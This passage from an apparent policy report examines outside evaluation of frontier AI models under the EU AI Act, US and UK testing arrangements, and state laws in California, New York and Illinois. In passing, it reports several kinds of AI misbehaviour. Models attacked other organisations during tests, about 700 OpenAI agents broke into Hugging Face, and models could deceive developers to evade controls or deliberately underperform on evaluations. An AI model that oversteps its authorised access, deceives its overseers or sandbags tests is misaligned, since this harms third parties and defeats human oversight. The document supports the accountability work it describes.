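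OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved. IT Pro reports that OpenAI also presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. The agreements may well satisfy the accord, which asks for independent assessment of safety controls, but they fall short of what Altman promised in September.

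Regulators have only begun to consider the subject. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November invites experts to a workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. The AI Office wants to discuss who should grade evaluators, on what grounds a provider could delay publication, how to settle disputes over scope, and the use of cooling-off periods and rotation for individual evaluators. Cooling-off periods and rotation would address a danger specific to embedded evaluation, that evaluators who spend months beside a company's staff may start to see its problems as the staff do, or hope to work there.

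### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

Independence and access are worth little if the developer ignores the results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined the public record of how companies respond. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described what might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

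The researchers then counted responses to the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. A response had to be specific and in proportion to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and attribute it explicitly to the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the findings, or 86%. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

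These figures count a company as not responding if it quietly fixed a flaw and told only the evaluator, so they do not show that companies ignored 86% of serious warnings. Companies often have good reasons to keep quiet about a security fix, as well as some legal and commercial reasons. If they had silently dealt with half of the 154 findings, the true response rate would be 57%. The public record can't show whether that guess is too high or too low.

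The sample also mixes very different kinds of evaluation. An academic who tests a released model may never contact its developer, whereas a hired evaluator reports directly to the company before release. If the company then fixes a flaw, the finding may never appear in a public report, and the count would miss a success. The count could also include changes that a company credited to an outsider but had already planned. Casper has also argued publicly for stronger outside scrutiny, by signing the Forum's letter and working on GovAI's paper.

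The study is much better evidence that outsiders can't verify what companies do with adverse findings. The AI Office could learn more about signatories of the Code, which must tell it whether and how outside evaluators influenced their decisions. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend adopting those industries' formal procedures for responding to a finding, correcting the problem and checking the correction.

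In some individual cases, outside findings have changed safeguards. In July 2025, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, found that an attacker could combine flaws in ChatGPT Agent to take over the computer systems the agent was using, with a success rate of about 50%. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company's work with government testers led to stronger safeguards. OpenAI also told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the weaknesses they found that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

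Outside criticism has also changed what a company publishes about risk. METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed little risk of catastrophe through automating AI research. It found significant problems, including too much reliance on a small staff survey. In May 2026, three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, METR (2026) said it expected the company to revise the public report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, even with the expected changes.

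METR's next review of the same subject, published on 5 November, reached a wider audience. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year before. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR could say this because it had seen about 11 weeks of internal data and a private version of the report, but Anthropic's redactions prevented it from publishing more detailed estimates.

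Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what caused the acceleration could help others go faster and increase the risk. That is a plausible reason to keep some details secret, but it also protects Anthropic's commercial interests. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* told readers that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers who trust METR can therefore judge how much a redaction matters.

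In these cases, companies repaired products and systems already in use, or revised documents about models they had already released. None of the cases shows an outside evaluator stopping or delaying a release. This may be partly because short testing periods before release leave companies little time to act on a finding, even if they want to.

### Harms outside the evaluators' remit

A good evaluation can still give false assurance if people think it covered more than it did. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights organisation, warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law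 appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

The new agreements with embedded evaluators are open to this objection because they concentrate on deceptive models, monitoring systems and dangerous weapons. Someone who hears that independent experts are working inside OpenAI might assume they have also checked whether its products discriminate against job applicants or give harmful advice to people in distress. A company could encourage this mistake by advertising the assessment without stating its scope.

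Developers describe more modest benefits. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association, says that "in appropriate contexts" outside assessments may help confirm safety claims, bring in independent methods and add expertise. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) similarly says that outside testing helps protect against blind spots. These are good reasons to use outside evaluators for catastrophic risks, where few people have the necessary skills, but they don't address CDT's point about what the evaluators leave out.

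The AI Evaluator Forum comes closer to an answer by saying that embedded evaluation should complement wider public transparency and access for other researchers, who could study harms that a company has not asked anyone to examine. Its examples of early use of AEF-1 include a mental health evaluation by Transluce, so the same terms can serve work on everyday harms. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote CDT's article, signed the Forum's letter three days after the article appeared.

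## Testing by governments

Governments also test models themselves. To do so they need access, which developers provide either voluntarily or because a law requires it. The European Commission has had the legal power to demand access since 2 August 2026. The American and British testing centres, CAISI and the AI Security Institute (AISI), rely on agreements with developers.

### How a European case begins

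The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice". In these informal talks, the AI Office and a provider discuss how the provider assesses and reduces risks. The Office held such dialogues for a year before it could use its enforcement powers, and it keeps those powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

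The European Commission's mildest formal power under the EU AI Act is to request information. Article 91 allows it to ask a provider for the documents the Act requires the provider to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

Suppose a provider reports that its new model cannot carry out a cyberattack on its own. The AI Office asks for the test records and finds that the testers gave the model no tools for running commands. The Office then knows that the test was weak, but not whether the model could carry out an attack with such tools.

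The Commission can then evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this on either of two grounds, after the AI Office has consulted the member states' AI Board:

- The Commission wants to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, and the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient.
- The Commission wants to investigate systemic risks at Union level from a model in the systemic-risk class, "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel.

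In the example, the missing tools would satisfy the first condition. The Commission can investigate systemic risk without a failed request for information, so it could move faster if it had reason to think a model was dangerous. The words "in particular" also mean it need not wait for an alert.

The scientific panel is a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The panel's rules on EUR-Lex, the Union's legal database, require at least a simple majority of members to support an alert, because an alert could affect the provider. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work. But it can't force an evaluation, since the Commission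 decides what to do with an alert.

### What the Commission's testers may see

Article 92 mentions access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording leaves open whether a provider could meet the requirement by offering only the API access that ordinary customers get.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, largely closes that gap. The Commission can demand the model's weights (its learned parameters), access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. Access may extend to everything the provider's employees can see. In its decision demanding access, the Commission can also set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection, which matters for agent tests that need many long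 runs.

These powers allow access at least as deep as white-box access, which no outside evaluator had used on a closed model as of January 2026. The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission could not demand a model's weights just to check how often it refuses a request. Once the Commission has specified the access, the provider may not impose technical or other limits that materially impede the evaluation.

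The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of what the Commission's testers do, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the provider could learn the test questions and train its next model to handle them. But without these logs, the provider loses a way to notice if someone misuses the access, which may expose its most valuable secrets.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to fill gaps in its own expertise. It may select them through an open call, a standing list or a procurement procedure, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Direct appointment would save time, but someone who voted for an alert could then be testing whether it was justified. A provider might fairly object to that, although someone who has already studied the suspected risk may also be the best person to test for it.

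The Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources when it judges an expert's independence. It must also consider the expert's contracts with *any* provider over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier work for the Commission. None of these factors automatically excludes an expert. That flexibility is probably necessary, because a rule against all recent contracts would exclude many of the people who know how to test these models. The provider can submit reasoned objections to an expert, and the Commission can end an appointment if the expert's independence comes into serious doubt.

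### Orders and fines

If an evaluation reveals a problem, the European Commission can use *Article 93* of the EU AI Act to request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and the appointment of a European representative. It can also request that the provider take measures to reduce a systemic risk, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores a request can be fined.

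The Commission can request that a provider reduce risk only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at Union level. It also cannot directly order compliance with Article 55, which contains the duty to test for such risks. In the earlier example, the Commission could fine the provider for a weak cyber test, but it would have to test the model itself or have an expert do so before requesting a better safeguard.

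The text attaches no such condition to restricting or recalling a model, although this would usually hurt the provider more. But the Commission may act only where "necessary and appropriate", and it would struggle to defend a recall in court without good evidence. During a structured dialogue with the AI Office, a provider can also offer to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

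*Article 101* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so one with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, ignored a request for information or answered it misleadingly, failed to carry out a requested measure, or refused access to a model.

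The provider first receives the Commission's preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to answer them, in no more than 50 pages. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, but each new step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court.

The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, because a fine after several years would do little about an immediate danger. The Commission can do this only if a risk of serious damage, for instance to health, makes the case urgent and there appears at first sight to be an infringement. A provider might argue that this goes too far for an implementing regulation. Articles 92 and 101 authorise the Commission to set out detailed arrangements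 for evaluations and for proceedings on fines, but neither mentions a power to block a release.

### Models that are not yet on the market

The day after the European Commission's powers under the EU AI Act took effect, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the Act does not clearly give it that power.

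Article 92 applies to "the general-purpose AI model concerned" and has no express rule on timing. But Article 2(8) excludes research and testing done before a model is placed on the market, so a company that is training a new model in California and has not yet offered it to anyone has a strong case for refusing access.

The European Commission could argue that Article 92 lets it evaluate models before release, because the article allows evaluations to assess compliance with duties under the AI Act, and some of those duties begin before release. In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the Commission accepts Article 2(8) as the general position but says that some duties, such as notification, documentation and risk assessment, explicitly or implicitly concern the development phase.

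The power to order interim measures somewhat supports this argument. Preventing a model "from being made available on the market" makes most sense if the Commission can act before people in the Union have the model. But the same words could cover a model already on sale that the Commission wants to keep from further customers. An implementing regulation also cannot extend the Act it implements. And a duty to notify or document does not necessarily imply that the Commission may run the model, because it can check compliance with either duty from documents.

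Two kinds of unreleased model are easier to reach. The first is a new version of a model already on the market. The Commission's guidelines, as quoted by PPC Land, treat the large pre-training run, the main phase of training, as the start of a model's life and count the provider's later development as part of the same model. If a company releases a model in March and trains it further until September, the September version might legally be the same model. If so, the company could not claim that the model had never been on the market, though it might still argue that the new training is excluded development work.

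The other case is a model that its developer already uses. Apollo Research argues that Article 2(8) applies only before a model is deployed anywhere, including inside the company, but acknowledges that the position of general-purpose models is uncertain. The Commission's questions and answers support this reading, since they exempt some purely internal uses from counting as placement on the market, but not internal uses of models with systemic risk. A developer that uses such a model only outside Europe could argue that it has not put the model into service in the Union.

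The Commission has a clear power to test released models, an arguable power to test new versions and models in internal use, and a weak claim to test a new model still in training or testing. Until the Court of Justice settles the arguable cases, the Commission will probably need the developer's cooperation for most tests before release, as the British and American governments do.

### The first requests for information

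The Commission began to use its powers within weeks by sending companies requests for information, but accounts differ on the date. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says the first requests were sent on 24 August 2026. He was well placed to know, as a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the AI Office. Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesman on 26 August as saying that more than 30 companies had been sent requests. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, which was published on the weekend of 29 and 30 August, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

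Accounts also differ on whether companies had to answer. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", and in some European procedures a company may leave a simple request unanswered. According to Mondaq, this applies when the AI Office asks about certain AI *systems*, for which it can send either a simple request or a binding decision. For general-purpose *models*, Article 91 makes no such distinction. It requires the provider to "supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows fines for failing to do so.

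Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen had also told the European Parliament, before the powers took effect, that requests for information would become mandatory in August. The requests were therefore binding despite their title. A company that ignored one might still ask for a lower fine by arguing that the title misled it.

In October, Virkkunen said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about 20 had received questions on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. This suggests that the figure of more than 30, which Mondaq gives for the copyright requests alone, is the total for both groups. The Commission had named no recipients at first, but Virkkunen also confirmed that they included OpenAI,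 Anthropic and Chinese companies.

The safety questions covered independent external evaluation, and Virkkunen said the Commission had also sent guidance on how to conduct one. She said it did so because advanced models are increasingly hard to assess, and assessing them takes great expertise and enough time. The Commission thus used the requests partly to tell companies what it expects of them.

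The Commission sent further questions on 6 November to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both disclosed that their models attacked other organisations during tests. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office but that it lacked an overall view, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which had taken place in Europe. The Office was still analysing the replies to its August requests.

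She admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and said that companies do not always know what their own agents are doing. A request for information cannot solve that problem, because a company can only report what it has noticed.

Virkkunen also said the AI Act requires companies to have outside experts test very capable models. That duty is in the Code, not the Act, so her remark may have been shorthand. But if the Commission reads Article 55 that way, it is likely to object if Meta and other companies that have not signed the Code rely on internal tests alone.

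### American access by agreement

U.S. government testing before release depends on what each developer has agreed to. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which set up a framework for access to each company's major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests.

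Such access can be useful. CAISI found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent through this kind of cooperation. But the public learns of a result only if the company or the government chooses to publish it.

President Trump added a second route with Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which focuses on cyber risk. The order gave federal agencies until 1 August to develop a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for access before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, leads this work with the White House and other agencies. A model's cyber abilities on the benchmark determine whether it is a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not define.

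The developer of a covered model is asked to give the government 30 days to review it before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 December and to the public in February, the government's review would begin on 1 November. That is three months before the public release, and before the partners used the model on their own systems.

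Thirty days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, roughly the testing period the Code gives as an example. That would be much longer than the week CAISI had with Claude Opus 4.6. But the window is only useful if the developer provides a version close to the one it will release and the agencies have people ready to test it.

Keeping the benchmark classified prevents developers from training models on its questions and withholds information that might help an attacker. But it also prevents independent researchers from checking whether the benchmark measures what matters, or whether officials have set the threshold so high that hardly any model is covered. Officials also need access to a model to run the benchmark that determines whether the model belongs in the access scheme, so a developer that refuses at the start may never learn whether its model would have been covered.

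The Congressional Research Service also notes that major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to identify the risks. The order relies on existing budgets, and it was unclear in July what resources the agencies would have for the technical work. Collecting sensitive details about several companies' models in federal systems would also create an attractive target for spies.

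The agencies that test models also have an interest in using them. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Developers therefore have a reason to cooperate with testers, who may become customers. But officials could also be reluctant to delay a model their colleagues want.

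The US government does not always rely on voluntary agreements with developers. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. A developer that declines a voluntary review may therefore still face government intervention. But occasional interventions like this give companies little guidance on how to avoid another, whereas Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act at least set out a procedure.

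### British access without a statute

AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. Developers give it access because they value its skills, which few others have, or because they want good relations with the British government, and the terms can change with each release. OpenAI and Anthropic have given it details of their filters, which a company would be unlikely to show to just any outsider.

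For example, this access allowed AISI to find that Claude Opus 5 could attack small, weakly secured business networks from the inside. This finding is more useful than a score on a set of puzzles because a business can compare its own network with the ones in the test. It does not show that the model could get into such a network from the outside or defeat a large bank's security team.

The arrangement worked less well for other models. AISI had access to Claude Opus 4.6 for only three working days. Anthropic refused to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and the institute had no legal power to require access.

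| | European Commission | CAISI agreements | Executive Order 14409 | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | AI Act | Agreement with each developer | Voluntary federal framework | Agreement with each developer |
| Access before release | Disputed; strongest for new versions and models in internal use | Yes, for major new models | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Yes, if the developer agrees |
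| Depth of access | Up to everything employees can see | As agreed | As agreed | As agreed |
| If a developer refuses | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | No statutory power to insist | No penalty in the framework | No statutory power to insist |

### What a refusal costs and what a power is worth

If a developer refuses access to a tester that relies on voluntary cooperation, the tester loses the chance to find flaws the developer could fix before release. It can test the public version later, but it may not get a helpful-only version or the model's full chains of thought.

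Developers are also unlikely to refuse access at random. A developer has most reason to keep testers out when it is in a hurry, wants to protect commercial secrets, or expects an embarrassing result. The models withheld for these reasons may be the ones that most need outside testing. Unlike some private evaluators, governments do not depend on developers for income, but without the legal power to require access, they still depend on developers to grant it.

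A legal power removes much of that dependence. The Commission can ask for the same access from friendly and hostile companies, and it doesn't have to worry that a critical report will prevent its next test. Companies may also cooperate in dialogues because they know a formal demand could follow, so the power can be useful even if the Commission rarely uses it.

But it might not have solved AISI's problem with Claude Mythos 5.1. Before the release, Anthropic could have used Article 2(8) to resist a European demand too, unless the model counted as a new version of one already on the market or Anthropic was already using it in the Union. The Commission's clearest advantage over AISI starts when a model is released.

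The Commission still needs people who can do the tests. Pisonero Hernández reported that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. If that unit were split evenly among the roughly 10 companies that received the safety questions, each company would get about four people, fewer than the six that METR alone has placed inside Anthropic. Each group would have to cover at least the four risks that the Code specifies, often for several models, while also reading reports and following up on incidents.

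The comparison is a little unfair, because the Commission does not need to repeat every test. It can concentrate on doubtful claims, hire experts and ask the provider for better evidence. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the Commission. Anthropic voluntarily offered ENISA access to Mythos before the Commission had the power to require it.

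But expertise is harder to create than a legal power. An inexperienced team with full access to a model's weights could still give the model the wrong tools, overlook deliberate underperformance and conclude that it was harmless. The provider could then cite that conclusion as evidence of safety. An experienced team with a week and a good interface might find the flaw, as CAISI and AISI have done. For models already in use, the Commission could hire experienced evaluators and use its powers to give them the time and access that voluntary testers often lack. Doing the same for models still in development would require a clearer rule in European law on access before release.

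## Disclosure and audit duties in the United States

California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish their own safety rules, and the states' attorneys general can sue developers that break them. Unlike the Commission, American states have not given themselves the power to test models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

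The three laws share most of their definitions. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The main duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The laws cover catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Harmful manipulation, which every signatory of the EU Code must assess, is not on the list. The definition also would not cover a model that did $10 million of damage to each of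 200 companies in separate incidents, although the total would be $2 billion.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, which safeguards it applies if so, and how it reviews those decisions and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house.

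The law lets the company choose the thresholds and tests, but breaking its own framework can cost the company up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 requires an assessment before release only indirectly. A large developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the catastrophic risk assessments the company carried out under its framework, and their results. A company that had done no assessments would struggle to write a compliant report, but one short benchmark might be enough if its framework required nothing more.

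SB 53 does not require outside testing. The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties, and the transparency report must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company could comply with both provisions by writing that it uses outside evaluators when it considers them helpful and reporting that none took part.

A summary can also leave out how little testing the outside evaluators were able to do. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing the Astra model before release, but SecureBio got only four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The public knows this because SecureBio disclosed it under the AEF-1 terms. Under SB 53, OpenAI might argue that it only had to say SecureBio had tested the model for biological risks, though a court could decide that "extent" in the law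 includes the length of the test.

SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about internal use. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request, and officials may receive them weeks after staff start using a model. The words "any assessment" also suggest that a company that made no assessment in a quarter has nothing to send, unless its framework committed it to making one.

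A developer can also change its framework, and if the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A company whose model had just crossed a threshold could therefore raise the threshold, release the model the next day and publish the change and its justification four weeks later. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, which might apply to a company that kept citing the old threshold in the meantime.

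The enacted law dropped a requirement for annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The bill still included the requirement in July 2025, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that colleagues had skipped a test would have to rely on California's general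 whistleblower law.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the amendments brought it closer to California's law. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main requirements match California's: a binding framework, a transparency report by the day of release, and quarterly summaries on internal use. Like California's law, it requires no outside test or audit, and it uses the same wording about the involvement of outside evaluators.

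New York is stricter on several smaller points. The framework must describe the company's methods "in detail". A developer needs the state's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation. A large developer must file a statement naming its main owners before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. But New York's act does not include whistleblower protections of its own.

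A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme, and large developers will pay for it. The office can make rules, including additional reporting and publication requirements. It could therefore require developers to publish how many days outside evaluators had with a model and whether they could fine-tune it. Its power over reporting and publication probably would not let it order a test.

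### The Illinois audit

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an annual audit begin a year later. A company that becomes a large developer after that has 90 days before the audit duty applies. The audit has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

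The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section requires developers to publish and follow a framework, publish transparency reports, send summaries on internal use, and avoid misleading statements about risk. It does not require them to have an outsider test a model.

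An outside evaluator under the EU Code has to test the model, while an auditor in Illinois could complete the audit without prompting it. Some descriptions blur this difference. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, calls Illinois the first state to require third-party audits "of artificial intelligence (AI) models". GovAI lists the Illinois audit and the Code's duty to bring in outside evaluators as two examples of third-party evaluation in regulation.

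The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. The company must provide all materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but may forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read them on company premises. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

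Under the Illinois act, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The act does not define "financial interest", which could soon matter for Anthropic. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company. According to NPR, Accenture also has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's products to businesses. If Anthropic chose Accenture as its Illinois auditor, the attorney general would have to decide whether this partnership counts as a financial interest or whether the term covers only something like shares.

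### How a weak test can pass an audit

Suppose a company promises in its framework to test each new model on 50 simulated network break-ins and to add safeguards if the model succeeds in more than half. The framework does not specify what tools the model will have. The company's staff test a model without any tools for running commands, and it succeeds in 5.

The auditor finds that the company ran all 50 tests, recorded the score correctly, had a senior manager review it, and published an accurate summary, so the company has complied. An evaluator who gave the same model ordinary hacking tools might see it succeed in 35 of the tests, well above the company's own threshold. The audit would still be correct, because the company did what it promised.

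The Illinois act does give the auditor some ways to question the test. If the company announced that its model could not carry out cyberattacks, the auditor would have to consider whether the statement was misleading. However, the ban on misleading statements exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. The company's framework must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. If the framework commits the company to a standard that requires testers to draw out a model's full ability, the auditor can check whether the testers did so.

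The depth of an audit therefore depends on how precise the company's framework is, which gives companies a reason to be vague. If a company promises outside evaluators 20 business days and gives them 15, the auditor has a deviation to report, but a competitor that promises only "appropriate" external testing can give them four days without deviating from its framework. Stelling and colleagues found plenty of such vague wording in companies' frameworks in 2025, before any of these laws applied.

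Audits can reveal problems that model tests miss. An auditor who reads the records may find that staff skipped a promised test, that a poor result never reached management, or that the person in charge of safety had no authority to delay a release. Any of these could make the company's next model more dangerous even if the current one is harmless. Requiring both audits and model tests would be sensible, with the auditor also checking whether the company gave its evaluators the access it promised.

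### California's rules for verifiers

California has begun to regulate AI auditors without requiring developers to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Under SB 813, the state will designate "independent verification organizations" for their expertise in assessing the risks of AI models and systems.

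The signed bill gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to act on how it will select and regulate these organisations, according to the legislature's digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consult working groups on standards and report their findings to the legislature. Each designated organisation will submit an annual report, starting no sooner than a year after its designation. The public is therefore unlikely to see the first reports before 2028, and may wait until 2029.

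CIO Dive says the organisations check compliance with state law, which would make them auditors. But the digest defines them by their ability to assess risk and identify suitable metrics and methods, which is closer to an evaluator's work. If the agency follows the digest, California will have a register for auditors and a separate designation for organisations that can judge whether a model is dangerous.

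The scheme is voluntary, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. Earlier versions gave it more force. Under one, if a certified model caused injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Another would have created a state commission to write minimum compliance standards and more advanced safety standards, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained in its analysis of that draft. The digest of the signed bill mentions neither provision.

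Dropping the legal presumption removed an obvious reason for developers to pay for verification. It also removed the risk that a lenient verifier could protect a careless company from lawsuits. Developers may still want to name a respected verifier in their transparency reports, and Illinois will create some demand for auditors from 2028. But so far California has done more to improve the supply of good verifiers than to get developers to use them.

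### SB 53 after its first months

The most detailed guide to putting SB 53 into practice is *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November 2026, before the law had applied for a full year. It describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Developers know most about their models, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims.

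The provisions for trusting developers are well developed, but those for checking them are much weaker, as Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted, because SB 53 gives no agency the right to inspect a developer's test records or run the model. Singer and colleagues themselves conclude that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. They add that the state still has to decide which companies the policies should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through information about incidents. One contributor to the report now works for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another works for Anthropic.

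The events of 2026 support calls for California to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. When about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, nobody died, and no one has put the damage near $1 billion. Under SB 53, the break-in would probably count as a critical safety incident only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception that a test was designed to provoke. That exclusion might not apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking ability, but the company could still argue that the other conditions were not met. The break-in may therefore have fallen outside California's reporting duty.

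Official figures will not be available until 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services begins to publish annual, anonymised reports on the incidents it has reviewed. The figures will cover incidents that developers reported and officials reviewed, but not those that developers missed or decided they did not have to report.

### The White House Accord and federal law

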